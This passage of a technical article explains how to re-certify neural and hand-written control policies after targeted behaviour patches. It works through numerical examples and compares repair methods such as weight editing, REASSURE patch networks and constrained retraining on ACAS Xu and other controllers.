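# Re-certifying a deployed control policy after a targeted behaviour patch

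## What a behaviour patch changes and what has to be shown again

A control policy, or controller, is a function that takes the observed state of a system and returns an action. The system may be an aircraft, a car, a robot arm or a docking spacecraft. The policy may be a page of hand-written code or a neural network, whose output depends on thousands or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers test or verify a policy before it enters service, and in regulated industries an authority approves it based on the results.

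Some policies turn out to misbehave in one identifiable set of situations. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, plotted the advice of an aircraft collision-avoidance network and found that it would advise a weak left turn towards an intruding aircraft when the intruder was in a certain band of positions behind and to the left. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, describe a robot policy that turns on a stove when the instruction uses the familiar words but picks up a plate when the instruction is paraphrased. The owner of such a policy wants to change its behaviour only in those situations.

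A change of this kind is called a behaviour patch. Re-certification means renewing the evidence, and where the law requires it the approval, on which the changed system may operate. Repeating all of the original work would be cautious but slow and expensive, so in practice evaluators need to determine how much of the old evidence is still valid after the patch.

### Policy, closed loop and patch

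The notation here follows *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023). A policy π maps each state to an action, and the dynamics f map the current state and action to the next state. From a starting state s₀, the first action is a₀ = π(s₀), the next state is s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), and so on. The sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … is a trajectory. The policy and system together form the closed loop, in which each action changes the next state the policy receives. A specification states precisely what the policy or the loop must do. The simplest safety specification names a set of unsafe states and requires that no trajectory from an allowed starting state enters it.

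Write π for the deployed policy, R for the patch region (the set of states in which the patch is meant to change the action) and π_new for the policy the owner wants there. The patched policy π' is then

π'(x) = π_new(x) for x in R, and π'(x) = π(x) for x outside R.

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use this piecewise form for systems that meet a new obstacle after deployment. They prove safety with barrier certificates, functions that separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones, but their description of the region's edge is useful with any method of proof. Here, the patch boundary means the edge of R together with the one-step transitions across it. Lv and colleagues collect those transitions in four sets: the last states before entry, the first states inside, the last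 states inside and the first states after exit. They compute the sets for the patched loop, which matters because a system that leaves R at a new place may re-enter it along a path the old system never took.

The owner now has three claims to establish. The inside claim is that the new action does what the patch is meant to do at every state of R the patched loop can reach. This is a claim about individual states, and a stricter version covers all of R, reachable or not. The boundary claim is that every transition into or out of R ends in a state from which the system stays safe. It covers everything that follows each transition as well as the transition itself, because the system has to remain safe afterwards.

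The elsewhere claim, that behaviour outside R is preserved, has two readings that are easy to confuse. The first is about states and requires π'(x) = π(x) for every x outside R, which the formula above makes true by construction. The second is about starts and requires that every start from which the old system met its specification still leads to success. Lu and colleagues write this second reading as a constraint on the repair, under which the successful starts under the old policy must be a subset of those under the new one. No formula for π' guarantees that, as a small example shows.

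### One vehicle on a line

A vehicle moves along a line, and each action u changes its position to x_{t+1} = x_t + u. It starts at 0, and the old policy always takes u = 1. Safety is checked only at the sampled positions, so the vehicle may jump over an unsafe interval. The original specification has one unsafe set, the interval (7.4, 7.6), and the old policy clears it by stepping from 7 to 8. After deployment, a new obstacle appears at (4.9, 5.1), and the old policy runs into it at 5. The owner chooses the region R = [4, 6) and tries two patches.

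| Step | Old policy, u = 1 everywhere | Patch with u = 2.5 in R | Patch with u = 2 in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5, in the new obstacle | 6.5 | 6 |
| 6 | – | 7.5, in the older unsafe set | 7 |
| 7 | – | – | 8 |

Both patches clear the new obstacle. With u = 2.5, the vehicle leaves R at 6.5, takes the old action there and lands at 7.5. The patch changes no action outside R, but it does change the state in which the vehicle leaves R. Starting from 0, the vehicle never reached 6.5 under the old policy. The unchanged action taken there now breaches a requirement that the system had met throughout its service.

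With u = 2 the vehicle leaves R at 6, which is on the old path, and then visits the same positions as before, each one step earlier. The earlier timing is harmless here, but if the older unsafe set were a stretch of road with crossing traffic, one step could matter, and the state would have to include time.

A check confined to R gets both patches wrong. Suppose the owner applies the new action once from every safe state in R and checks whether the next state is safe. The bad patch, u = 2.5, passes because the only states it would send into (7.4, 7.6) are those between 4.9 and 5.1, which are already in the obstacle. It then fails one step beyond what the check covers. The good patch, u = 2, fails the check because it would send 5.5 to 7.5, although the vehicle never reaches 5.5 under that patch. Whether a patch is safe depends on which states the loop visits and on what happens after it leaves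 R.

In general, a trajectory that never enters R is exactly the old trajectory, because at each step the same state gives the same action, which gives the same next state. Once a trajectory enters R, this argument no longer holds. The old evidence applies again only if someone shows that the system comes out of R at a state whose future has already been checked, as at 6.

### Reachable sets and false alarms

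A real system can start anywhere in a continuous range, so verifiers track sets of states instead of single paths. The reachable set contains every state the closed loop can visit from a given set of starts. If the vehicle may begin anywhere in [0, 0.1], the patch with u = 2 takes it through [4, 4.1], [6, 6.1], [7, 7.1] and [8, 8.1], and every later set lies further to the right. None of these sets overlaps an unsafe interval, which proves that the vehicle stays safe from every start in [0, 0.1] for all time. With u = 2.5, the sets are [4, 4.1], [6.5, 6.6] and [7.5, 7.6], and the last overlaps the older unsafe interval.

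A counterexample is a state, set or trajectory that a verifier returns as a violation or possible violation. It shows where the system fails, but the repair often belongs earlier. The last action before the failure at 7.5 is the old u = 1, taken at 6.5, but the action to change is u = 2.5, taken at 4. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that this gap can be much longer in realistic systems. For example, a car may be going too fast for braking to help many steps before it hits anything. Their repair method steps backwards from the failure until it finds a time when a different action still leads to safety.

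For most controllers, nobody can compute the reachable set exactly. Kresse and colleagues note that the problem is formally undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. For a physical system, this set must also cover the motion between samples, which the example of the vehicle on the line left out. If the over-approximation doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the system is safe to the extent that its model is right. An overlap may be a false alarm, because the system may never reach the unsafe states in it.

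In the vehicle example, a false alarm can arise if the verifier rounds outward, widening its set by 0.01 at each end at every step. From the single start 0, with the good patch u = 2, it computes [0.99, 1.01], then [1.98, 2.02], and by step 4 it has [3.96, 4.04]. The part of that interval below 4 lies outside R, where the policy still takes u = 1, so the computed set reaches the obstacle at 5. The verifier returns a counterexample, although the vehicle is at exactly 4 at that step and in no danger.

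The owner can ask for tighter sets or enlarge the region. With R = [3.9, 6), the region contains all of [3.96, 4.04], and the computed sets avoid both unsafe intervals. At step 5 the set straddles 6 and splits in two, but both branches avoid the unsafe intervals. The vehicle's actual path from 0 is the same as before, so the larger patch has only made the proof succeed.

Kresse and colleagues met the same situation in a simulated car that steers around two obstacles. The original controller had no unsafe runs in 1,000 sampled trials, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Their repair changed the action in 39 cells of the controller's grid, and the proof then succeeded. The sampled trajectories almost never visited some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the trials had missed rare unsafe behaviour or the verifier's over-approximation was too coarse.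 An owner who insists on proof may therefore change behaviour that was never wrong, and would then have to account for each such change under the elsewhere claim.

Reachable sets also give a first indication of what still holds after a patch. Sets computed for times before any trajectory enters R stay valid, but later ones may not, so after each repair Kresse and colleagues restart the forward computation from the earliest step that the change affects.

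### Three ways to build a patch

The piecewise formula describes what the owner wants. Whether the actual change has that form depends on how someone makes it.

One way to patch a policy is to edit the network's weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur start with a patch specification, which lists the regions where the network's output should change and those where it should stay the same. They then search for a few weights to alter. Changing five weights removed the dangerous band from their collision-avoidance network. However, every input passes through the same network, and Fu and Li (2021) warn in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that changing even a single weight can have a global effect on the output.

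Fu and Li therefore leave the old weights unchanged and add a patch network that applies its full correction in R and fades to zero a short distance outside it. The fade keeps the repaired function continuous, but it creates a thin band in which the action is neither the old one nor the new one. If the vehicle's good patch has a band 0.1 wide, a vehicle at 3.95 takes the halfway action 1.5 and arrives at 5.45, and the patch then moves it to 7.45, inside the older unsafe set. The band therefore has to count as part of R in the three claims. Kresse and colleagues avoid the band by working with controllers that take one constant action in each cell of a grid. Their patch adds a stored correction in the chosen cells and exactly zero in all others.

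The third way is to retrain the policy on the cases it got wrong. This needs no special architecture, but it can change the policy anywhere. On a cruise-control task, Kresse and colleagues retrained controllers on their failures mixed with 100,000 transitions of the original safe behaviour, which were meant to preserve that behaviour. The retrained controllers' outputs still differed from the originals' at about 97% of states on average, compared with about 8% for the cell-by-cell patch. The count includes any difference above one millionth, so many of the changes may be trivial, and both kinds of controller passed verification. But the owner of a retrained controller can't use the way the patch was built to support any part of the claim about behaviour elsewhere. Lu and colleagues add that adjusting parameters to fix the policy for one group of starting states may break it for another.

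### Proof, bounded difference and tests

Evidence for the claims comes in three grades. A proof covers every state, transition or starting state that the claim ranges over, assuming the model of the system is right. A bounded difference is a computed limit on how much the new policy's output can differ from the old one's over some set of inputs. It is useful when the two policies are not identical, but it limits only the actions, so someone still has to work out its effect through the system's dynamics. For example, the two patches for the vehicle differ by only 0.5, but the vehicle crashes under one of them.

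Tests are the weakest grade of evidence and the most common. A regression test repeats earlier tests on the changed system to find behaviour that was correct before and no longer is. For a deterministic program, this is nearly a direct check of the claim that behaviour elsewhere is unchanged, but it is much less direct for a robot in a detailed simulator. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) edited the weights of a robot policy and compared the old and new versions from identical simulator seeds. When they also reran unchanged policies, about a third of the paired outcomes flipped between success and failure. On one task, an unedited policy succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, then in only 8 when the same 16 were repeated.

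Noise on that scale hides side effects. Abbas and Seraj calculate that when about 30% of pairs disagree, a comparison of 32 pairs can detect a change in the success rate 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, only if the change is at least about 27 percentage points. That threshold falls to 19 points with 64 pairs, 14 with 128 and 10 with 256. A patch that broke one run in twenty somewhere outside its region would probably pass even the largest of these tests. Their edit showed no significant harm on 13 other tasks, but most were tested with only 16 or 32 pairs, far too few to rule out harm. They say that deployment would need broad regression checks.

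Zhang and colleagues changed 65 rows of the table in which a robot policy looks up the word pieces in its instruction. If an instruction contains none of the pieces stored in those rows, the policy reads no changed row, so given the same images and the same random noise it must produce exactly the same action. This proves the elsewhere claim for single inputs, with R defined as a set of instructions. In tests, no outcome changed across 430 trial episodes whose instructions contained none of the edited pieces, as the proof predicts. Success on the 335 instructions that did contain them rose from 74.3% to 87.5%.

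When Zhang and colleagues replayed 22 saved inputs, the old and new policies gave identical actions. When they ran the simulator afresh, the robot was in the same state each time, but the first camera images differed between runs by one brightness level in at most 16 values. Even a difference this small can grow over an episode. Two runs outside R may therefore end differently through no fault of the patch, even if the policies give identical actions on saved inputs.

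### The region as the controller observes it

Those images also show that the policy receives only an observation, never the state of the world, so R has to be a set of observations for the patch to act on it. In Kresse and colleagues' circuits, the logic that switches on a correction uses the same digitised measurements as the controller, each compared with a series of thresholds.

For the vehicle, a small difference is enough to cause a crash. Suppose it is at 4 and its sensor reads 3.99. The reading is outside [4, 6), so the patch stays off and the old action takes the vehicle into the obstacle. Starting the region at 3.9 instead of 4 would cover a sensor error of up to 0.1, but it would also switch the patch on in some states where the owner had not asked for it.

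The gap is wider with cameras. A patch for stopped school buses, such as the one Waymo made to its robotaxis, can act only when the car's software detects a school bus, so an argument about how the car behaves near buses also needs evidence of how often the software detects them. If a state inside the intended region and a state outside it produce the same observation, no patch to the policy can make it behave differently in the two.

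## Patching an aircraft collision-avoidance network: edited weights and added patch networks

The network that advised a turn towards the intruder belongs to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its networks takes five numbers describing the position and velocity of the aircraft and the intruder, and scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right). The system issues the advisory with the best score. ACAS Xu has a family of these networks and picks one according to its last advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

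The networks suit research on repair because they are small, with about 13,000 weights each, and because a wrong answer has an obvious physical meaning. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues also tested them against a set of safety properties and found a violation, which gave researchers a known fault to repair. The main repair methods date from 2019 to 2023, as do the running times and size limits below. Research has continued, and *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) still cites two of these methods.

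### Why exact repair is possible

An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 nodes. Each node forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A node is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. The network inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off nodes form a convex region with flat sides. Within each region, the network computes a single affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

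In 2019 Sotoudeh and Thakur computed the regions exactly for eight two-dimensional slices of an ACAS Xu network's input space. On each slice they fixed the speeds and heading and varied only the intruder's position. Each slice contained about 31,000 to 39,000 regions and took 10 to 13 seconds to compute.

These regions allow a requirement over a whole area of inputs to be checked at finitely many points, provided the permitted outputs form a convex set, one that contains every point between any two of its members. The region boundaries divide the area into pieces. Because the network is affine on each piece, it maps the piece to a shape whose corners are the images of the piece's corners. If the output is permitted at every corner, it is therefore permitted everywhere in the area. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these corners key points.

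A toy network from Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, shows how this works. It has one input x, and for x between 0 and 2 it computes

y = −max(x, 0) + max(x − 1, 0).

The output y falls from 0 to −1 on the region [0, 1] and stays at −1 on [1, 2]. The owner wants y to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x in [0.5, 1.5]. At the key points, y is −0.5 for x = 0.5 and −1 for both x = 1 and x = 1.5, so the requirement fails at two of the three.

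Repairing an ordinary network at its key points is awkward because changing a weight can also move those points. If the weight on x in the second term goes from 1 to 2, the term becomes max(2x − 1, 0). Its slope changes, but the node also switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, which moves the region boundary and the key point on it. Every candidate change would therefore need a new list of key points.

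The remedy is to run two copies of the network side by side. The first copy keeps the original weights and only determines which nodes are on. The second copy uses those settings to compute the output, and the repairer changes only the second copy's weights. Before any edit, the pair computes exactly the original function. An edit can change the affine functions on the regions but not the boundaries between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur called this a masking network in 2019. Their 2021 version, the decoupled network, also handles activation functions other than ReLU.

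### Changing one weight at a time

Sotoudeh and Thakur used the two copies in a simple search for the 2019 patch. For each weight in a chosen layer and each key point, they computed the interval of changes to that weight that would give the required advisory at that point. They then applied the change that fell inside the most intervals and repeated the process. Five steps, each taking about 16 seconds, produced the patch that removed the wrong "weak left" band.

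The search raised the share of constraints met from 99.6% to 99.98%, but it didn't satisfy all of them. The share was presumably so high at the start because a patch specification also lists the areas where the advice should stay the same. With 30,000 key points, a typical number for these patches, about six constraints would remain unmet. The result is therefore not a proof, even on the slice that the patch targeted.

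To check the effects elsewhere, Sotoudeh and Thakur plotted a second slice with both aircraft flying 50 km/h faster. The band patch raised the share of constraints met there from 99.7% to 99.8%. Another patch, meant to make the boundary between "strong left" and "strong right" symmetrical, raised its own share from 88.9% to 95.6%, but it also created a small area of "strong right" inside what had been "weak left". They saw this side effect because they had plotted that slice, and the method does not detect similar ones on slices that nobody plots.

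### Repair as a linear program

The 2021 method replaces the search with a linear program, which minimizes a linear cost subject to linear inequalities. Fast solvers exist for such problems. The method works because the output at any fixed input depends linearly on the weights of any one layer in the second copy.

In the toy network, let Δ be the change to the weight on x in the first term. If the other weights stay the same, the outputs at the three key points are −0.5 − 0.5Δ, −1 − Δ and −1 − 1.5Δ, and each must lie between −0.8 and −0.4. The smallest repair is Δ = −0.2, which gives −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7. If no change to the chosen layer can satisfy the constraints, the solver proves that no such change exists.

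The owner asked for a change on [0.5, 1.5], but the edited weight acts on every positive input. At x = 0.25 the output moves from −0.25 to −0.2, and at x = 2 it moves from −1 to −0.6. Sotoudeh and Thakur guarantee the smallest change to one layer's weights, measured by a norm the user picks, but this guarantee does not limit how far the output moves at inputs outside the repaired region.

The edit can also make the function discontinuous. In a second example, the output must lie between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5 and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The smallest repair raises one weight by 0.6 and another by about 1.13. After this repair, the output falls to −1.6 as x approaches 1 from below, then jumps to about −0.47 just above 1. Such a jump may do no harm in a network that only ranks advisories, but a controller whose output sets a steering angle would give very different commands in nearly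 identical states.

For their ACAS Xu experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur used the network and the property that Katz and colleagues had shown it to violate. The property permits either of two advisories across a five-dimensional set of inputs. Their algorithm for finding affine regions could handle only two dimensions on a network of this size, so they chose ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations. The method also needed a convex requirement, which "one advisory or the other" is not, so at each key point they required whichever of the two permitted advisories already had the higher score.

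The repair problem had a solution only for the last layer. The repair took 21.2 seconds, and the repaired network provably satisfies the property at every point of the ten slices. Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested it on two sets of 5,466 points each from outside the repair. It was right at every point in the set that the old network had got right, and at 5,176 points (94.7%) in the set that the old network had got wrong.

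They compared this with fine-tuning, which continues the network's training on a sample of points from the slices. It broke 650 of the 5,466 points that had been right, and after 78 minutes it still had 181 errors on its own training points, where the original network had only 3. (Other researchers have retrained ACAS Xu networks in a way that keeps existing safety certificates, but ordinary fine-tuning has no such safeguard.)

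Finding no losses in 5,466 points is a good test result. If the points were independent draws, we could be 95% confident that the true rate of loss was below about one in 1,800. However, Sotoudeh and Thakur found the faulty test points on only 12 slices and sampled the correct ones similarly, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with independent draws. The method also doesn't ensure a low rate of loss. When they used it to correct up to 752 misclassified photographs in an image classifier, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points, even with the best choice of layer.

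The proof inside the patch region is also limited to ten flat slices. These contain infinitely many inputs but have no volume in the five-dimensional input space, so an aircraft in flight would almost never be exactly on one of them. The property should hold throughout the region, but it still fails at the 290 faulty points that the repair missed.

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, removed the need for a second copy. Their repaired network has the same structure as the original. The solver may change only the weights of one layer and the biases (the constant terms) of that layer and all later ones. To keep the problem linear, they add constraints that hold nodes on or off at the inputs under repair. These constraints are sufficient for a repair but not necessary, so in principle the solver can miss a repair that exists.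 The method accepts any convex region that the owner can describe by its corners, including regions with more than two dimensions. Tao and colleagues report that it was faster, scaled better and generalised better than both the 2021 repair and Fu and Li's method, on tasks that included ACAS Xu.

Editing the weights doesn't confine the change to the repaired inputs. In a small example from Tao and colleagues, the repair has to bring the outputs at x = −1.5 and x = −0.5 to within 0.1 of zero. The solver changes one weight in the first layer and raises the output bias from −0.5 to −0.2. The new bias also raises the output by 0.3 at every positive input.

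### Adding a patch network instead

Fu and Li's patch-network method, REASSURE, replaces the original network f with f + h_A, where h_A is the patch and A is the affine region that contains the faulty input. They build h_A from a support network, which detects whether an input is in A, and an affine correction.

Suppose A is the set of inputs x that satisfy the inequalities a_i x ≤ b_i for i in a list I, and write |I| for the number of inequalities and σ for the ReLU. The support network is

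g_A(x, γ) = σ( Σ_i g(b_i − a_i x, γ) − |I| + 1 ), with g(z, γ) = σ(γz + 1) − σ(γz).

Each term g is 1 if x satisfies its inequality and 0 if x violates it by 1/γ or more, and it falls linearly between those points. If x satisfies all the inequalities, the terms add up to |I| and g_A is 1. If any term is 0, the sum is at most |I| − 1 and g_A is 0. A larger γ makes each term fall to 0 over a shorter distance, which gives the patch a sharper edge.

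The affine correction is p_A(x) = cx + d. A linear program chooses c and d so that f + p_A is permitted everywhere in A and the largest correction in A is as small as possible. Fu and Li then combine the two parts as

h_A(x, γ) = σ(p_A(x) + K g_A(x, γ) − K) − σ(−p_A(x) + K g_A(x, γ) − K),

where K is at least as large as the correction can be at any input. Inside A, where g_A is 1, the K terms cancel and h_A equals p_A. Where g_A is 0, neither ReLU receives a positive number and h_A is exactly 0.

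The paper's running example is the network f(x) = σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + σ(2x₁ − x₂), which has two inputs between 0 and 1 and should keep its output between 0 and 2. The output leaves that range only within A, a region with four corners where both nodes are on. In A, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, so the output at (0.9, 0.9) is 2.6.

| Corner of A | Original output | With −½x₁ − ½x₂ added | With −½x₁ − x₂ + ½ added |
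|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Fu and Li give −½x₁ − ½x₂ as the correction. It repairs the worst corner but breaks the requirement elsewhere in A, because it pushes the value at (0.2, 0.4) below zero. This looks like a slip in the illustration rather than a flaw in the method, since their linear program would rule out that correction. The correction in the last column satisfies the requirement at every corner, and its largest change is also 1.

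The table also shows that the patch can change outputs that were already acceptable. At (0.5, 1), the original output of 1.5 was fine, but the patch halves it. This happens because REASSURE repairs whole affine regions, which may contain many inputs at which nothing was wrong. The new outputs there still meet the specification, but an owner who wanted to change outputs only in the faulty states has to count them as side effects.

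Fu and Li prove several theorems about the construction:

- **Soundness:** the repaired network satisfies the specification.
- **Completeness:** the method always finds a patch. The 2021 repair has no such guarantee, and on ACAS Xu it failed for every layer but the last.
- **Limited side effect:** if γ is large enough, the output is unchanged on every affine region that doesn't touch A, and a neighbouring region that satisfied the specification still satisfies it.

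They also prove that, for large enough γ, no other ReLU network that is affine on A and meets the specification has a smaller maximum change in output. Sotoudeh and Thakur instead minimize the change in the weights.

### What happens next to the patched region

The point (0.48, 1) lies just outside A, because A requires 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and the value there is −0.04. The original output is 1.48. With γ = 10, the support network outputs 0.6 at this point. The full correction, from the last column of the table, is −0.74. Since K is 1, h_A is −(0.74 + 0.6 − 1) = −0.34, and the repaired output is 1.48 − 0.34 = 1.14.

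Both 1.48 and 1.14 are permitted, so the example agrees with the theorem on limited side effects. But the output has changed by about a quarter at an input outside the repaired region. The theorem guarantees that the patch preserves compliance in neighbouring regions, which is weaker than preserving behaviour. If the specification covers only the area the owner was worried about, neighbouring regions beyond that area have no requirement to meet, so the patch may turn a sensible advisory there into a poor one without contradicting the theorem.

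Raising γ makes the affected strip narrower. Along the edge of the square where x₂ = 1, the patch with γ = 10 fades out between x₁ = 0.5 and about x₁ = 0.463. With γ = 100 the strip is about a tenth as wide, and the output at (0.48, 1) is 1.48 again. The output still has to change by about 0.7 across the strip, so the change is ten times as steep. For a controller with a noisy sensor, a very sharp edge behaves almost like the jump that a decoupled network can have.

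Fu and Li prove that a sufficient value of γ exists but leave finding a lower bound to future work. An owner who picks γ = 10 therefore can't rely on the theorem alone and has to check the neighbouring regions at that value.

One part of the claim about behaviour elsewhere needs no such check. Whatever the value of γ, the patch is exactly zero wherever the input violates at least one of A's inequalities by 1/γ or more. If the owner defines the patch region R as A plus that margin, the old and new networks give identical outputs everywhere outside R. None of the methods that edit shared weights guarantees this. An owner using them can add areas to the specification where the advice must stay the same, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did in 2019. The 2021 method would then prove the advice correct in those areas, but each one adds constraints that may leave no solution. Outside the listed areas, the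 owner can only test the network's behaviour.

### A direct comparison

Fu and Li compared their method with the 2021 repair on HCAS, a simplified, three-input relative of ACAS Xu. The network was required to advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and 87 affine regions violated this requirement. To measure side effects, they used the mirror-image requirement ("strong left" for an intruder from the right), which 79 regions satisfied before the repair. The original network's accuracy was 97.9%. Each cell of the table gives the share of those 79 regions that no longer satisfied the mirror-image requirement after the repair, then the repaired network's accuracy.

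| Faulty regions repaired | REASSURE | 2021 repair, first hidden layer | 2021 repair, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0%, 98.1% | 4%, 89.6% | 16%, 71.4% |
| 20 | 0%, 98.1% | 8%, 83.1% | 66%, 70.5% |
| 50 | 0%, 98.1% | 8%, 83.8% | 66%, 70.5% |
| 87 | 0%, 97.8% | 0%, 85.6% | 66%, 70.5% |

Both methods repaired every region they were given. Sotoudeh and Thakur had edited the last layer on ACAS Xu without losing any test points, but here the same kind of edit broke two-thirds of the regions that had been correct. The two results don't contradict each other, since the networks and requirements differ, but they show that an owner can infer little about the next repair from a clean regression test on the last one. Even the first-layer edit that broke none of the 79 regions reduced accuracy by 12 points.

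Fu and Li ran the rival method themselves, so the comparison calls for some caution. Their zero counts are also less informative than they look, because the two requirements cover areas that don't meet, with relative headings half a turn apart, and a patch in one should have no effect in the other. The count confirms that the patch is local but doesn't test the strip around it, where outputs do change.

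REASSURE was also faster. It repaired all 87 regions in 2.5 seconds, while the 2021 method took 26 seconds, and listing corners took nearly all of that time. But each region REASSURE repairs adds 66 parameters on average, so 87 regions add about 5,700 to a network that began with roughly 3,000. The 2021 method doubles the network once, however many repairs it makes. For very large networks, Fu and Li suggest attaching the patch to a later layer, which needs far fewer parameters. The patch is then local in that layer's internal features rather than in the inputs, so the owner loses the guarantee that made the method attractive.

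### From correct advice to a safe flight

All of these guarantees cover only the map from inputs to outputs, not the closed loop. The patch u = 2.5 left the policy exactly unchanged outside the patch region, which is the most REASSURE can guarantee, and the vehicle still crashed. A safety verifier has also failed to verify a cruise controller patched with REASSURE.

In ACAS Xu, a patch can also change which network the system uses next, because it chooses each network based on the previous advisory. If a patch turns "weak left" into "weak right", the aircraft is in a different place a moment later, and the system may then use a network that the unpatched system would not have used at that point in the encounter and that the repairer may never have examined.

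Checking the closed loop is a separate computation, which Sotoudeh and Thakur did in 2019 for three other controllers. They joined each piecewise-affine neural network to an affine model of the system it controlled, which made each step of the closed loop piecewise affine as well, and computed the exact reachable set step by step. A pendulum had to keep its angle and angular velocity within 0.5 of zero, from starting values within 0.35. Every reachable state stayed within those limits for 50 steps, but at the 51st the pendulum could exceed them. In an hour of computing, they verified 25 steps for a quadcopter and 13 for a satellite. Each of these models had two state variables, while an ACAS Xu encounter has five.

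## Retraining on the failing starts while protecting those that work

The repairs to ACAS Xu began with a list of inputs and the outputs permitted there. Many owners have no such list. They have a start from which the closed loop fails, perhaps hundreds of steps later, and they don't know which action was wrong. They can still retrain, because they only have to supply the failing starts and a way to score each run, and an optimizer then searches for better weights. But retraining has no defined patch region, so the claim about behaviour elsewhere has to be read in its second sense: every start that led to success before must still do so.

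### Why fine-tuning reaches every state

Each step of fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on the new training cases. Suppose the policy for the vehicle on a line is u = wx + b, with w = 0 and b = 1, which gives the old action u = 1 everywhere. The owner wants u = 2 at x = 4 and takes one gradient step on half the squared error there, with a step size of 0.05. The step moves w to 0.2 and b to 1.05. This raises the action at x = 4 to 1.85, but it also raises the action at x = 8 to 2.65, a change about twice as large, even though x = 8 was not in the training data.

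Training a neural network on one state usually changes its output at other states too. For a small gradient step, the change at another state is proportional to the inner product of the output gradients at the two states. Each gradient measures how strongly each weight affects the output at that state. The product is zero only if the two outputs depend on no common weights or if the effects cancel.

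Reinforcement-learning researchers call the resulting changes churn, which *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines as unexpected changes in a network's outputs for states outside the training batch. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measured churn in DQN, an algorithm that scores every action and takes the best. In a typical run on Atari video games, a single gradient update changed the chosen action in about 10% of states. This figure doesn't predict what fine-tuning will do to a finished controller, because those networks were still learning and a tiny change in score can flip a choice between two nearly equal actions. But a repair usually takes hundreds of gradient updates.

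The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old cases into the new training data. If the vehicle's owner adds two old cases, u = 1 at x = 0 and u = 1 at x = 8, the best-fitting straight line for the three points is u = 1.33 everywhere, which is wrong at all of them. A more flexible network could fit all three, but the data would not determine its output between them. Replay also did not keep the retrained cruise controllers close to their originals. Kresse and colleagues cite the risk of new failures as a reason to repair with explicit constraints instead of retraining.

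### Overriding the old policy or imitating it

Kim and Uther (2006), in *Patching Approximate Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, left the old solution unchanged and stored corrections in a separate table. The table holds new estimates of future reward for some pairs of state and action, and the policy uses the old estimates for the rest. It picks the action with the highest estimate. The table starts from places where the old model of the world proves inaccurate and grows backwards to the states that lead there. To limit this growth, Kim and Uther added an entry only if it immediately affected the policy's choice.

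Kim and Uther tested the patch on a taxi in a 5-by-5 grid after making 40 of its moves unreliable or costly. The patch raised the old policy's expected reward in the altered grid from −6.38 to 0.58, compared with a best possible reward of 1.02. It needed about 1,036 of 3,000 possible entries, because a bad move in one square also changes the best choice in the squares before it. When they capped the table at 800 entries, the reward fell to −1.21. A table like this leaves the policy unchanged in every state without an entry, but it is practical only when there are few enough states to list.

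Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, paired a neural network with a backup safety controller that uses a model of the system to predict violations and overrides the network when it predicts one. In their driving simulation, the car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds. The network took 0.0003 seconds to make a decision, but the backup took 0.39 seconds, so they wanted a network that rarely triggered the backup.

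Their naive repair fine-tunes the network on recordings of the safe runs that the network and its backup produced together. Their preferred repair first adjusts those recordings to match what the old network would have done as closely as possible while keeping them safe, then trains on them. They tested both repairs on a simulated car that drove well around a roundabout until a frictionless patch made it skid out of its lane. After either repair, the car recovered from the skid without the backup.

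Zhou and colleagues then removed the ice. The naively repaired car steered inward where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane, while the other car stayed near the middle. The network receives the car's position, velocity and heading, but nothing about the road surface. Until a skid begins, its inputs do not distinguish ice from dry road, so any correction it makes in advance for ice also applies on a dry road.

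Staying close to the old policy reduces such side effects but doesn't rule them out. The method minimizes an average difference in action, so a new policy can be close to the old one on average and still fail from a start that used to work. The evidence of safety is also thin, because each new network in the driving repair was tested on only ten runs. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

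### Repair with Preservation

Lu and colleagues replaced closeness with a constraint on starts. (Their group's earlier method, in Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, repaired a controller for a single fixed start.) Write S_s(π) for the starts from which policy π succeeds and S_f(π) for those from which it fails. The problem, which they call Repair with Preservation, is to find a policy π' that

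maximizes the volume of S_f(π) ∩ S_s(π'), subject to S_s(π) ⊆ S_s(π').

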